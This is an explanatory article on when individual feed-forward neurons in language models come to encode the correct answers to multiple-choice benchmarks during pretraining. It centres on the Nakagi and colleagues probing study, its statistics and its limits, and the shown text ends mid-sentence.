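# When and how single neurons come to carry task information during language-model pretraining

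## Neurons, checkpoints and benchmark questions

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining, the long first stage of its development, adjusts billions of the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This objective does not explicitly include answering exam questions, but after training on enough text the network answers many of them correctly. It can do so only if some of the numbers it computes while processing a question have come to depend on which answer is right.

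When during pretraining does a neuron's activity come to depend on the correct answer, and do different kinds of question draw on the same neurons? The most direct evidence comes from Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025), in *Triple Phase Transitions*, who scored neurons at many points in the training of four models with about seven billion parameters each. The scores are one part of a study that mainly compares language models with the brain activity of people watching films. In the model they examined most closely, neurons with high scores on a test of academic knowledge tended to have high scores on a test of school science too, while scores on a commonsense test were almost unrelated to either.

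### The feed-forward block and its neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 layers. For each input token, the model holds a vector of 4,096 numbers, and every layer adds to that vector twice. First, an attention block adds information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward block, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), adds a result computed from that token's vector alone. The vector is therefore a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the total into a score for each possible next token.

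A neuron, in the sense used throughout, is one hidden unit of a feed-forward block. In the older form of the block each neuron has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights, and Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, write the whole block as a sum over its $m$ neurons, here without the constant terms:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma\!\left(w^{\text{in}}_i\cdot x\right)w^{\text{out}}_i$$

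Here $x$ is the input vector from the residual stream. Its product with the input weights is large when $x$ points in roughly the same direction as they do. The nonlinear activation function $\sigma$ then transforms this number; a common choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, one number per token position. The block multiplies each neuron's output weights by its activation and adds up the results, so a neuron with zero activation contributes nothing.

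In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what such neurons respond to. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the fragments often shared a last word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television programmes. But single neurons seldom determined a feed-forward block's output. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the block's highest-scoring token differed from that of every individual neuron in it.

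The models in the study by Nakagi and colleagues all use a gated variant of the block, SwiGLU, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed along with several relatives. A gated neuron has two vectors on the input side, and its activation is a product:

$$a_i=\mathrm{Swish}\!\left(w^{\text{gate}}_i\cdot x\right)\times\left(w^{\text{in}}_i\cdot x\right),\qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

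The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third to keep the comparison with the older block fair. The gated versions still predicted text better. He offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Many have since followed *GLU Variants*, but according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the theoretical reasons for the improvement remain poorly understood.

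Gating allows a neuron's activation to be strongly positive or strongly negative. If the gate product is 2 and the input product is 3, the activation is about 5.3. If the input product is −3, the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron subtracts its output weights from the stream instead of adding them. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that strong activations of both signs occur, and that flipping the signs of a neuron's input and output weights together leaves its effect unchanged. Whether a neuron's activation rises or falls when an answer is correct is therefore partly an accident of training. A measure that counts only large positive activations would miss the information a gated neuron can carry in large negative ones.

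According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), OLMo 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units in each feed-forward block, or about 352,000 neurons across its 32 layers. The feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of the layers' parameters, the same share that Geva and colleagues gave for the older design. Unusually, OLMo 2 normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, so a neuron's contribution depends on the size of the block's total output as well as on its own activation.

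In the central study, Nakagi and colleagues describe their data as the neuron activations of the MLP layers but do not specify which numbers these are. They may be the values of the hidden units just described, or the 4,096 numbers that the block outputs. In the second case, each "neuron" would be one coordinate of a sum to which every hidden unit contributes, so a high score would not identify any particular hidden unit.

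### Tokens as the clock of training

Pretraining begins with random weights. At each step the model predicts every next token in a batch of text, and an algorithm shifts all the weights slightly to raise the probability the model assigns to the actual next tokens. For OLMo 2 7B, one batch is 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. Over 95% of its pretraining text comes from the web.

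Training steps are a poor measure for comparing models' progress because batch sizes differ. In a thousand steps, OLMo 2 7B processes 4.2 billion tokens, while a model in the Pythia family, from the research group EleutherAI, processes 2.1 billion. Researchers therefore measure progress by the number of tokens a model has processed. This is still a rough measure when the models are trained on different text.

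A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one moment of training. With checkpoints, a researcher can ask the model the same question after 10 billion training tokens and after 3 trillion, and compare what the same neuron does. The problem of representational drift is whether the neuron keeps its role or the information moves to other neurons while the model's behaviour stays the same. The final weights alone do not allow such a comparison, and Walsh and colleagues note that most openly downloadable models are only the end products of a long process.

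*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists what a suite of models needs for research on training: public models and data, a known data order, checkpoints that researchers can link to the exact text processed so far, and a consistent design across sizes. The Pythia suite contains 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each with 154 checkpoints over about 300 billion tokens. Eleven of each model's checkpoints fall within the first 512 steps, counting the untrained model. In one case study, after about 65,000 steps (45% of training), models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose terms were frequent in the training text. Earlier checkpoints of the same models showed no link between term frequency and performance.

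Other open projects followed. Amber, the LLM360 project's model, came with its code, data, data order and intermediate checkpoints. *LLM360* (2023) lists these in a comparison that shows other developers disclosing less and less. OLMo 2 has thousands of checkpoints. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses the 7B version as its main model and considers it the best model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints for the purpose. The practice is spreading to newer models such as OLMo 3, which *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) covers along with Pythia and OLMo 2.

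Nakagi and colleagues used four models, each with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. The four include LLM-jp, which comes from a Japanese research collaboration, and OLMo-0724, an earlier member of the OLMo family.

| Model | Main training languages | Tokens at first and last checkpoint | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | English | 1 billion to 3,896 billion | 28 |
| OLMo-0724 | English | 4 billion to 2,724 billion | 23 |
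| LLM-jp | Japanese and English | 4.2 million to 1,258 billion | 27 |
| Amber | English | 3.5 billion to 1,259 billion | 18 |

Only the LLM-jp series covers the first steps of training. When the study appeared, the LLM-jp project had released only the final checkpoint, so outsiders could not yet repeat that part of the study. The OLMo-2 series stops at the end of the main pretraining stage, before a short second stage in which the developers continued training on selected text, instructions with answers, and mathematics, then averaged three versions to make the finished model.

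The spacing of checkpoints also limits how precisely researchers can date a change. In the OLMo-2 series, the checkpoint at about 302 billion tokens is followed by one at about 629 billion. If a neuron begins to track the correct answer between these two checkpoints, researchers cannot tell when in that interval it did so. The interval covers more tokens than the entire training run of a Pythia model.

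### The four benchmarks and the five-shot prompt

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Nakagi and colleagues used four multiple-choice benchmarks in English and Japanese. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects, including law and medicine, and their version has 13,571 questions. ARC (AI2 Reasoning Challenge) has 7,778 questions on elementary science, such as why a magnet sticks to a refrigerator door. CommonsenseQA (CSQA) has 10,957 English questions about everyday concepts. HellaSwag has 9,658 questions, each of which describes a scene in a sentence or two and offers several continuations, only one of which makes sense.

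One MMLU question in the prompts, on American criminal law, asks which of four items is not an exception to the rule that police need a warrant for a search: (A) cold pursuit, (B) a search incident to a lawful arrest, (C) items in plain view or (D) a stop and frisk. The right answer is cold pursuit, so the model has to write the letter "A". ARC and HellaSwag also use letters, while CSQA uses the digits 0 to 4. One CSQA question asks for the title of the highest commander in a colony. The options are windmill, squad leader, student council, chief and governor, and the model has to write "4" for governor.

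A model fresh from pretraining continues text and has had no separate training in taking tests. Researchers therefore use few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples before the real question. The prompts here are five-shot. Each opens with an instruction to choose an option and reply with its symbol only, followed by five questions with their options and correct symbols. The prompt ends with a sixth question, its options and a heading for the response. The examples leave the model's weights unchanged and only make it more likely that the next token will be a letter or digit of the right kind.

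Nakagi and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of this prompt. Because this type of transformer processes text from left to right, only the activations at that token can reflect the whole question and all its options. The model also produces the answer symbol from that position, so a neuron active there could carry information about warrants and searches, or only about the letter the model is about to output.

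Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's output exactly matches the correct symbol. A model that outputs random option letters scores about 25% on a four-option test, and one that outputs random option digits scores about 20% on CSQA. A model that has not yet learned the format and continues with other text scores close to zero. Low accuracy early in training can therefore result from either a lack of subject knowledge or a failure to answer with a symbol.

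### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple statistical model that researchers fit between a network's activations and a label to test whether the two are related. For each question in a large set, the researcher records the activations and the label, such as the correct option. The researcher fits the probe on part of the set and tests it on the rest, because a relation found only in the questions used for fitting may be chance. Most probes predict the label from the activations, but Nakagi and colleagues predict each neuron's activation from the answer label.

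Zhang and colleagues used an even simpler method on the encoders (the input-processing halves) of two models unlike those above. They ranked labelled texts by one neuron's activation and measured how strongly the texts with the positive label were concentrated at the top. They then repeated this in networks with random weights, because among thousands of neurons some will correlate with any label by chance. The best neurons in the pretrained models scored clearly higher than the best in the random networks.

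A successful probe shows that information can be read from the activations. This can happen without the model behaving correctly, and vice versa. A neuron may track the correct option at a checkpoint where the model still answers wrongly, because later layers don't use it or because other neurons outweigh it. A correlation also doesn't show whether a neuron makes an answer more or less likely. Gerstner and Schütze compared input and output weights in 12 models and found that neurons in the early and middle layers tend to strengthen the direction they respond to, while those in later layers tend to weaken it. A late neuron that responds to a tentative answer "C" might therefore be making "C" less likely.

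In the opposite case, a model answers correctly although no single neuron's activation reveals the answer. Many researchers doubt that neurons are the right unit of analysis. According to Gerstner and Schütze, Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that networks store interpretable features as overlapping directions, so that each feature involves a combination of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues took a middle position in 2023, arguing that the combinations are small and that some consist of just one neuron. If a combination of neurons encodes the answer to a benchmark question, each neuron in it may be only weakly related to the label, and a neuron-by-neuron search will date the answer's appearance too late or miss it.

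## How the information in one neuron is measured

Nakagi and colleagues scored neurons with a method from brain research. In the main part of their study, they used a language model's activations to predict the signal from each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue in a scan. In the neuron analysis, they used the same software to predict each neuron's activation from the correct answer to a question. A neuron scores high if this prediction works well on new questions. They call the score "probing accuracy", but "probing score" is less misleading because the measure is a correlation, not a percentage of right answers.

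### From the prompt to the score

For each question in a benchmark, the researchers give a checkpoint a five-shot prompt and record every neuron's activation at the last token. They leave out prompts that are too long for the model. The result is a list of activations for each neuron, one per question.

Next they build a matrix with a row for each question and a column for each answer option. The correct option gets a 1 and the others get a 0, so a four-option question with the answer C has the row (0, 0, 1, 0). The matrix contains no information about the question's subject or wording, the text of the options, or the model's answer.

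Nakagi and colleagues use four-fifths of the questions for fitting and the rest for testing. The team's Japanese conference paper on the same study (中木, 多田 and colleagues, 2025, in *Triple-Phase Transition*) reports 10,856 fitting questions and 2,715 test questions for MMLU, and 8,765 and 2,192 for CSQA. They split MMLU "by subject", which could mean that they divided each of the 57 subjects 4:1 or that they held out whole subjects. Holding out whole subjects would be the stricter test. If law questions appear in both parts, a neuron that is very active on law questions will seem to carry information about the letter D if D happens to be the most common answer in law.

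The researchers then fit a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Let $a_j$ be the neuron's activation on question $j$, and $k(j)$ the correct option. Written with a constant term $b$, the regression finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_j\left(a_j-b-w_{k(j)}\right)^2+\lambda\sum_k w_k^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ pulls the weights closer to zero. The researchers choose $\lambda$ separately for each neuron by 4-fold cross-validation. They divide the fitting questions into four parts, fit on three parts with various values of $\lambda$, and test on the fourth, repeating this until each part has been used once for testing. For MMLU, they shuffle the fitting questions first so that each part contains a mix of subjects.

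Finally, they use the fitted weights to predict the neuron's activation on the held-out questions and compute Pearson's correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The correlation is 1 if the two rise together in a perfect straight line and about 0 if they are unrelated. To describe a whole layer, they average the correlations of all its neurons or count how many neurons have correlations in each interval of 0.01.

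The meaning of a score depends on the direction of prediction. A classifier that predicts the answer from a whole layer divides its weights among the neurons, so if two neurons carry the same information, it may rely on only one of them. When researchers instead predict each neuron separately, both get the same high score, because a neuron's score doesn't depend on the other neurons. A layer's average score therefore doesn't measure how much the layer as a whole encodes, because a thousand copies of one weak signal raise the average as much as a thousand different weak signals.

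### The score as a share of variance

Each row of the matrix contains a single 1, so the regression can predict only as many different activations as there are options. Without the penalty, its prediction for every question with the answer C is simply the neuron's mean activation on the fitting questions with the answer C. The penalty moves these means towards the overall mean. If each option is correct on $n$ fitting questions, the prediction for option $k$ is

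$$\hat a_k=\bar a+\frac{n}{n+\lambda}\left(\bar a_k-\bar a\right)$$

where $\bar a_k$ is the option's mean and $\bar a$ the overall mean. With 2,714 MMLU questions per option and a penalty of 1,000, for example, the fraction is 0.73, so each predicted deviation from the overall mean is 73% of the observed one. But a correlation stays the same when all the deviations shrink by the same factor. If the options are equally frequent, then, the choice of penalty has no effect on the score, and the procedure amounts to comparing four averages.

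The score depends on how far apart these averages are compared with the neuron's other variation. Let $V_b$ be the variance between options, meaning the variance of the option means, and let $V_w$ be the variance of activations among questions with the same answer. When the fitting set is large enough to estimate the means well, the covariance of predicted and actual activations is $V_b$ (leaving out the shrinkage, which cancels). The correlation is therefore

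$$r\approx\frac{V_b}{\sqrt{V_b}\,\sqrt{V_b+V_w}}=\sqrt{\frac{V_b}{V_b+V_w}}$$

In other words, the score is approximately the square root of the share of the neuron's variance that lies between options.

Take a neuron whose mean activation is 1.2 when A is correct and 0.4 when B, C or D is correct. Its activations have a standard deviation of 1 among questions with the same answer, and the four options are equally frequent. The overall mean is 0.6, so the mean for A is 0.6 above it and the other three are 0.2 below it:

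$$V_b=\frac{0.6^2+3\times0.2^2}{4}=0.12,\qquad r\approx\sqrt{\frac{0.12}{1.12}}\approx0.33$$

Differences between options account for about 11% of this neuron's variance. If its activations follow a bell curve for each option, a question whose answer is A has a higher activation than a question with another answer in about 71% of random pairs. Someone who guessed the correct option from this neuron's activation alone would be right about 33% of the time. This matches the score only by coincidence, because a neuron unrelated to the answer would score about 0, but guesses based on it would still be right 25% of the time.

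The score treats strongly negative and strongly positive activations alike, because reversing the sign of every activation also reverses the sign of every prediction. It also stays the same if all of a neuron's activations double during training, so researchers can compare checkpoints whose activations differ in typical size.

The score does change when the amount the neuron's activation varies for other reasons changes. Suppose the neuron in the example also responds strongly to a question's topic, so that the variance among questions with the same answer is 4 instead of 1. The gap between A and the other options is still 0.8, but the score falls to 0.17. A score can therefore rise during training because the option means move apart or because the neuron becomes less sensitive to everything else. The option means and the spread at each checkpoint would make these two changes easy to distinguish,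 but Nakagi and colleagues report only the correlation.

The number of options has a smaller effect. With five equally frequent options, as in CSQA, the same gap of 0.8 and spread of 1 give a score of 0.30.

### Sampling noise

On $n$ held-out questions, the score of a neuron unrelated to the answer varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For ARC and HellaSwag, the numbers of held-out questions below follow from the 4:1 split.

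| Benchmark (English) | Held-out questions | Standard deviation of a chance score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2,715 | 0.019 |
| CSQA | 2,192 | 0.021 |
| HellaSwag | about 1,930 | 0.023 |
| ARC | about 1,560 | 0.025 |

The noise is small for a neuron like the one in the example. If its true score is 0.33, most samples of 2,715 questions will give a score between 0.29 and 0.36. Low scores are harder to interpret because, in a layer with 4,096 neurons unrelated to the answer, about 200 would score above 0.03 on MMLU by chance, and the highest would score about 0.07. A researcher who picks the top neurons has to compare their scores with this chance maximum rather than with zero.

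Very weak signals also score slightly too low because noise in the fitted means makes the predictions worse. This hardly matters with the MMLU fitting set, where a neuron with a true correlation of 0.05 would score about 0.047 on average.

A layer's average score is less noisy than a single neuron's score, but neurons in the same layer tend to vary together, so averaging reduces noise less than it would if they were independent. Even a small rise in the average can be real when most of the individual scores are indistinguishable from chance.

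### Information the score misses

Many neurons could help answer a question and still score close to zero. For example, a neuron might be active on law questions and inactive on physics questions. The correct answers to the law questions are A, B, C and D in similar proportions, so the neuron's mean activation is about the same for every option. Its score is therefore close to zero, even though its activations may identify the topic perfectly.

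The same is true of a neuron that responds to the content of the answer. In the question about warrantless searches, the correct option, "cold pursuit", had the letter A. If the options were in a different order, the correct letter might be C, but a neuron that responds to the idea of cold pursuit would activate about as strongly. Over thousands of questions, an answer's content has almost no relation to its letter. The score measures only information that the model has already linked to the position or symbol of an option, so a model could have learned the relevant law or biology long before any neuron's score rises.

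A neuron might also detect that the prompt asks for a single letter. Such a neuron would help the model follow the format, but it would be equally active whichever letter is correct.

The regression can miss even information about the correct letter, because it compares only mean activations. Suppose a gated neuron's activation is +2 or −2 with equal probability when A is correct, and always 0 otherwise. The size of the activation would then be enough to tell whether A is correct. But the mean activation is 0 whichever option is correct, so the neuron's score is also 0. A regression on squared activations would detect the relation. It is unknown how many neurons behave like this on benchmark questions.

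The measurement also misses neurons that are active only earlier in the prompt. A neuron might respond to the right option while the model processes that option's text. Attention then carries the information to the last token, where the neuron itself may be inactive.

### Hidden units or block outputs

Nakagi and colleagues probably count each output of an MLP block as a neuron (4,096 per layer in OLMo 2 7B), but their papers leave some doubt. In the main paper, they write of "neuron activations", which would normally mean the hidden units (11,008 per layer). In the conference paper, they describe the recorded values as the output of the MLP layer. The number of neurons scored per layer would settle the question, but the text of neither paper gives it. The code would also settle it, and the team promised to release it once a journal or conference had accepted the paper.

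*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the notion of a privileged basis to explain why we might expect single hidden units to be meaningful. A feed-forward block applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, so training can give each unit its own role. The residual stream has no such step. In a standard transformer, one could rotate the residual stream's coordinates, adjust all the matrices that read from it or write to it, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. Each new coordinate would be a different mixture of the old ones and would have a different probing score. Gurnee and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect features to line up with single coordinates of the residual stream, apart from quirks of the optimisation algorithm.

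Block outputs also mix the hidden units. If one hidden unit's activation depends strongly on the correct letter, hundreds of output coordinates may depend on it too, and each would appear as a separate high-scoring "neuron". Two hidden units can cancel in a coordinate where their output weights have opposite signs. If Nakagi and colleagues scored block outputs, the number of high scores in a layer is therefore a poor guide to the number of hidden units involved. The average score would still show whether and when the block's output as a whole came to depend on the answer.

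### Other ways to score a neuron

Other researchers have used the word "neuron" just as loosely. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, apply it to any dimension of a model's internal representation, including the output of a whole transformer block. They trained a single classifier on all these dimensions to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights. To keep the weights interpretable, they added two penalties to the classifier's loss:

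$$-\sum_i\log P_\theta(t_i\mid w_i)+\lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

Here $t_i$ is the correct label for word $w_i$, and $\theta$ are the weights. The $\lambda_1$ penalty on the weights' absolute values sets many weights to zero and so favours a few focused neurons. The $\lambda_2$ penalty on the squared weights favours spreading the weight over groups of neurons that vary together. Using both penalties is called an elastic net.

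The ranking worked well for some properties and badly for others. BERT, an early text encoder, has 9,984 neurons on this definition, and a classifier that used all of them labelled parts of speech with 96% accuracy. When Durrani and colleagues kept only the top-ranked 20% and set the rest to zero, accuracy was 90%, compared with 28% when they kept a random 20%. On a more complex grammatical task, accuracy was 75% with the top 20% and 71% with a random 20%. If information is spread over much of the network, a neuron's place in such a ranking means little. Durrani and colleagues zeroed neurons only in the classifier's input, not inside BERT, so the experiment tests the ranking but doesn't show whether BERT uses those neurons.

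Gurnee and colleagues limit the classifier instead. Their k-sparse probe uses at most $k$ neurons, so with $k=1$ it predicts the label from a single neuron. They applied it to more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models, using the activations of hidden units immediately after the nonlinear function. Searching all sets of neurons quickly becomes impractical as $k$ grows, so they first select the neurons whose mean activation differs most between texts with and without the property. This difference is similar to the probing score, which also takes the spread of activations into account.

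They evaluate a probe by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of positive cases that the probe finds). For the earlier neuron with means of 1.2 and 0.4, a probe that predicts "A" whenever the activation is above 0.8 would have a precision of 39%, a recall of 66% and an F1 score of 0.49, assuming bell-shaped activations. A probe that always predicts "A" would score 0.40. Numbers from the two studies are not comparable, because the same neuron scores 0.33 on one scale and 0.49 on the other, and the values for chance also differ.

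Precision and recall also hint at what else a neuron responds to. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. The results depend heavily on the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues describe a search for a neuron that detects politicians. If the negative examples are all random words, the search may find a neuron that responds to people in general, and if they are all names, it may find one that responds to anything political. The scores of Nakagi and colleagues only contrast one answer letter with another, which is why they don't reflect topic or format.

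Correlating a neuron's activation with some other quantity can recover part of what is lost. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend earlier work on "skill neurons", whose activations predict the label of a classification task. They freeze a 1.8-billion-parameter model and train a soft prompt of 20 vectors, which take the place of ordinary tokens after the question. Then they compute Pearson's correlation between each hidden unit's activation at those positions and any number they can attach to the question. With a label of 1 for "A is correct" and 0 otherwise, the example neuron would again get 0.33, because the other three options have the same mean.

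The number can be something other than a label, such as the model's loss on each question, which Zhao and colleagues used for multiple-choice arithmetic. The loss is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The questions with the lowest activations of one selected neuron were multiplications in which the last digit of the product was enough to identify the right option. For example, 56,510 times 52,373 must end in 0. No one had labelled this shortcut beforehand, and a search by answer letter would not have found it, because the shortcut works whichever letter the correct option has.

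The method can produce chance findings of its own because Zhao and colleagues keep each neuron's highest correlation across 20 positions, which raises the scores of unrelated neurons too. They describe their results as correlational and leave causal tests to future work. Average-precision scoring, which Zhang and colleagues used to rank texts by a neuron's activation, is also correlational. Unlike these methods, attribution patching estimates a neuron's effect on the model's output.

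### Control tasks and untrained models

A probe can succeed by memorising its examples. To check for this, Durrani and colleagues used control tasks, an idea from a 2019 paper by Hewitt and Liang. They gave every distinct word a random label, keeping the label frequencies of the real task, and trained the probe again. Because the random labels are unrelated to grammar, the probe can only learn them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

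For parts of speech in BERT, a classifier using all 9,984 neurons had a selectivity of only 14 percentage points, because it also got about 82% of the random labels right. With the 400 top-ranked neurons, accuracy on the real task was almost unchanged at 96%, but accuracy on the random labels fell to about 64%. High accuracy from a classifier that uses many neurons is therefore weak evidence that a model represents grammar.

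Memorisation is much less likely to affect the probing score, because each neuron's regression fits only four or five weights to thousands of questions and is scored on questions not used for fitting. The useful control here would be to shuffle the correct letters among the questions and repeat the procedure many times. Unlike the calculation above, this would show how high the best neuron in a layer scores by chance without assuming that neurons vary independently.

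An untrained model serves as a control for correlations that don't come from training. A transformer with random weights still mixes information from the whole prompt into the last token, including surface features such as the length of each option. If question writers tend to make the correct option longer, some neurons in an untrained network may correlate with the correct letter. The correlation would persist on new questions, and shuffling the letters would remove it without showing its source. Only the part of a trained model's score above the untrained level can be due to training.

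Nakagi and colleagues report no control task, untrained baseline or significance test for their neuron scores. They did test significance for the brain data, by shuffling each voxel's measured signal in blocks, comparing the real correlation with those from the shuffled data, and correcting for the large number of voxels. The same kind of test would have worked for neurons. The LLM-jp series, which begins after a single training step, is the closest thing to an untrained baseline, but they do not use it as one.

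They partly filled this gap by also running the MMLU questions in Japanese translation, with the same correct letters. In the two mainly English OLMo models, the late rise in scores appeared only with the English questions. Option length alone is unlikely to explain the rise, because a correct option that is longer in English will usually be longer in Japanese too. The comparison can't show whether the neurons reflect knowledge of the subject or the letter the model is about to write, because a model that can't follow the Japanese questions will usually also fail to select the correct letter.

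## When the scores rise during training

In the study by Nakagi and colleagues, benchmark accuracy rises twice during training, but the neurons' probing scores rise only the second time. The first rise in accuracy comes after about 1 to 10 billion tokens. Accuracy then stalls until about 300 billion tokens, when it and the probing scores begin to increase together. The pattern appears in OLMo-2, OLMo-0724 and LLM-jp, with similar results on all four benchmarks.

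Nakagi and colleagues attribute the first rise in accuracy to instruction following. A model that has learned to reply with a letter gets some questions right even by guessing. The flat probing scores support this explanation, because learning to reply with a letter doesn't make a neuron's activation depend on which letter is correct. The probing scores rise only when accuracy rises again, after 300 billion tokens, as the model chooses the correct letter more often.

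In the brain-scan part of the study, predictions of brain activity made from the same checkpoints improved sharply in the first stage, got worse during the stall and recovered slightly in the third stage.

### The layers involved

The time course shows the average score of all neurons in one late layer of each model (layer 25 in OLMo-2 and LLM-jp, and layer 30 in OLMo-0724). Nakagi and colleagues also plotted the distribution of individual neurons' scores in layers 5, 15, 25 and 30 of OLMo-2, at checkpoints after 302, 1,259 and 3,896 billion tokens. On the English MMLU questions, the distribution in the later layers moved towards higher scores from each checkpoint to the next, so scores were still rising at some point after 1,259 billion tokens. The plots don't show whether the same neurons scored highest at each checkpoint.

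Nakagi and colleagues also looked for the layers in which the model's answers improve. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer. The token with the highest probability is the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

| Model | Layers where probing scores rise | Layers where answers improve | Layer in the main results |
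|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 19–32 | 22–32 | 25 |
| OLMo-0724 | 25–32 | 28–32 | 30 |
| LLM-jp | 19–32 | 20–32 | 25 |

In each model, the scores start to rise one to three layers before the logit lens answers improve. This would make sense if feed-forward blocks add information about the correct letter over several layers until it outweighs everything else in the residual stream. But the differences are small, and the researchers give no numerical criterion for where a rise begins.

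### Other languages and a weaker model

The third stage depends on the language of the questions. LLM-jp, which was trained on roughly equal amounts of Japanese and English, shows it in both languages. The two OLMo models show it only in English. Poor translation can't fully explain why they don't show it in Japanese, since LLM-jp improves on the same questions. Nakagi and colleagues also tested OLMo-2 on a Chinese version of MMLU and again saw no transition. Hundreds of billions of training tokens therefore don't raise the scores unless the model has also learned the language of the test.

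Amber, the fourth model, was trained mainly on English text but never got past instruction following on the benchmarks. Its last checkpoint comes after 1,259 billion tokens, almost the same number as the last LLM-jp checkpoint, yet LLM-jp reached the third stage. The number of tokens alone therefore doesn't determine whether or when a model reaches that stage.

Amber's probing scores are harder to interpret. Nakagi and colleagues describe their late increase as "slightly attenuated" and attribute this to the model's weak performance. The scores still rose, however, and if Amber's accuracy stayed at the level of instruction following while they did, its neurons began to track the correct letter before the model could use that information. This is the only sign in the study that the scores might rise before behaviour improves, and it comes from one model.

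### How abrupt the third stage is

Nakagi and colleagues call the three changes phase transitions and write that neurons important to a task "emerge abruptly in later layers". Part of this impression comes from the logarithmic axis of their plots, where 1 to 10 billion tokens takes up as much space as 100 billion to a trillion. Suppose a score grew at a constant rate, from 0 at the start of training to 1 at 3,896 billion tokens. It would be at 0.003 after 10 billion tokens, 0.08 after 302 billion and 0.32 after 1,259 billion. On the logarithmic axis, the stretch from 1 to 302 billion tokens takes up 69% of the width, so the curve would look flat for most of the plot and then rise steeply, even though the score grew at the same rate throughout.

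The spacing of the checkpoints has a similar effect. The OLMo-2 checkpoints are at most about 42 billion tokens apart up to 302 billion tokens, and about 250 to 340 billion apart after that. The third stage begins almost exactly where the checkpoints become sparse, so a gradual increase over 300 billion tokens would look like a jump. LLM-jp and Amber each have only three checkpoints after 302 billion tokens, too few to distinguish a jump from a gradual increase.

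Sparse checkpoints also weaken the claim that the timing is the same across models. Nakagi and colleagues chose checkpoints with similar token counts in all four models. If the scores began to rise at 320 billion tokens in one model and at 600 billion in another, the first increase in both would appear at the same checkpoint, at about 629 billion.

The choice of layers also favours clear transitions. The researchers picked layers in which brain prediction, probing scores and benchmark answers all change, and then showed those with the most prominent changes. This selection matters less for the probing scores than it might have, because they rise in 14 of OLMo-2's 32 layers. But we can infer little about the typical layer from the sharpness of the curve in layer 25.

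One result suggests a relatively sudden change. Nakagi and colleagues gave OLMo-2 descriptions of film scenes at every checkpoint and correlated the activations from different checkpoints. Activations were very similar within each stage and changed considerably between stages. The third stage covers more than three trillion tokens, so if its checkpoints resemble one another more than they resemble those just before 300 billion tokens, the activations changed faster around that point than they did later. However, the descriptions contain no multiple-choice questions, so the result concerns the model's activations in general and doesn't show when the scores rose.

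### Answers that a probe finds before the model gives them

Other studies have found information inside a network before it appears in the network's behaviour. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters on eight tasks, including copying, sorting, addition and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, and most training runs had more than 200 checkpoints. Billa dates a capability to the first checkpoint at which accuracy reaches 50% and stays there for three checkpoints in a row.

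At each checkpoint, Billa trained a linear classifier on the final layer's activations to predict the correct next token of the answer. Just before the smallest model acquired five-digit copying, the model got none of the answers completely right, but the classifier predicted 81% of the tokens correctly. Just before it acquired multiplication, the model got 44% of the answers completely right, and the classifier predicted 76% of the tokens correctly.

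These pairs of numbers are not directly comparable, as Billa acknowledges. The model gets credit only for a complete answer, while the classifier gets credit for each token. A model that gets each digit right 76% of the time, independently of the others, gets a three-digit product right $0.76^3\approx44\%$ of the time. This matches the smallest model's accuracy on multiplication, so the difference in scoring could explain the entire gap for that model.

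The gap is equally doubtful in another task, where the model compares two numbers and writes LESS, EQUAL or GREATER one character at a time. The smallest model got 49% of answers right and the classifier got 94% of characters right. But the first letter determines the rest of the word, so guessing the G in GREATER correctly half the time and then completing the word would get 93% of its characters right on average. The copying task is better evidence of a gap. If each digit were right 81% of the time, independently of the others, about 35% of answers would be correct, but the model got none right.

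Billa also measured how many dimensions the activations occupy. The measure, RankMe, starts from the singular values of the matrix of activations, which express how much the activations vary along each of a set of independent directions. Dividing them by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and

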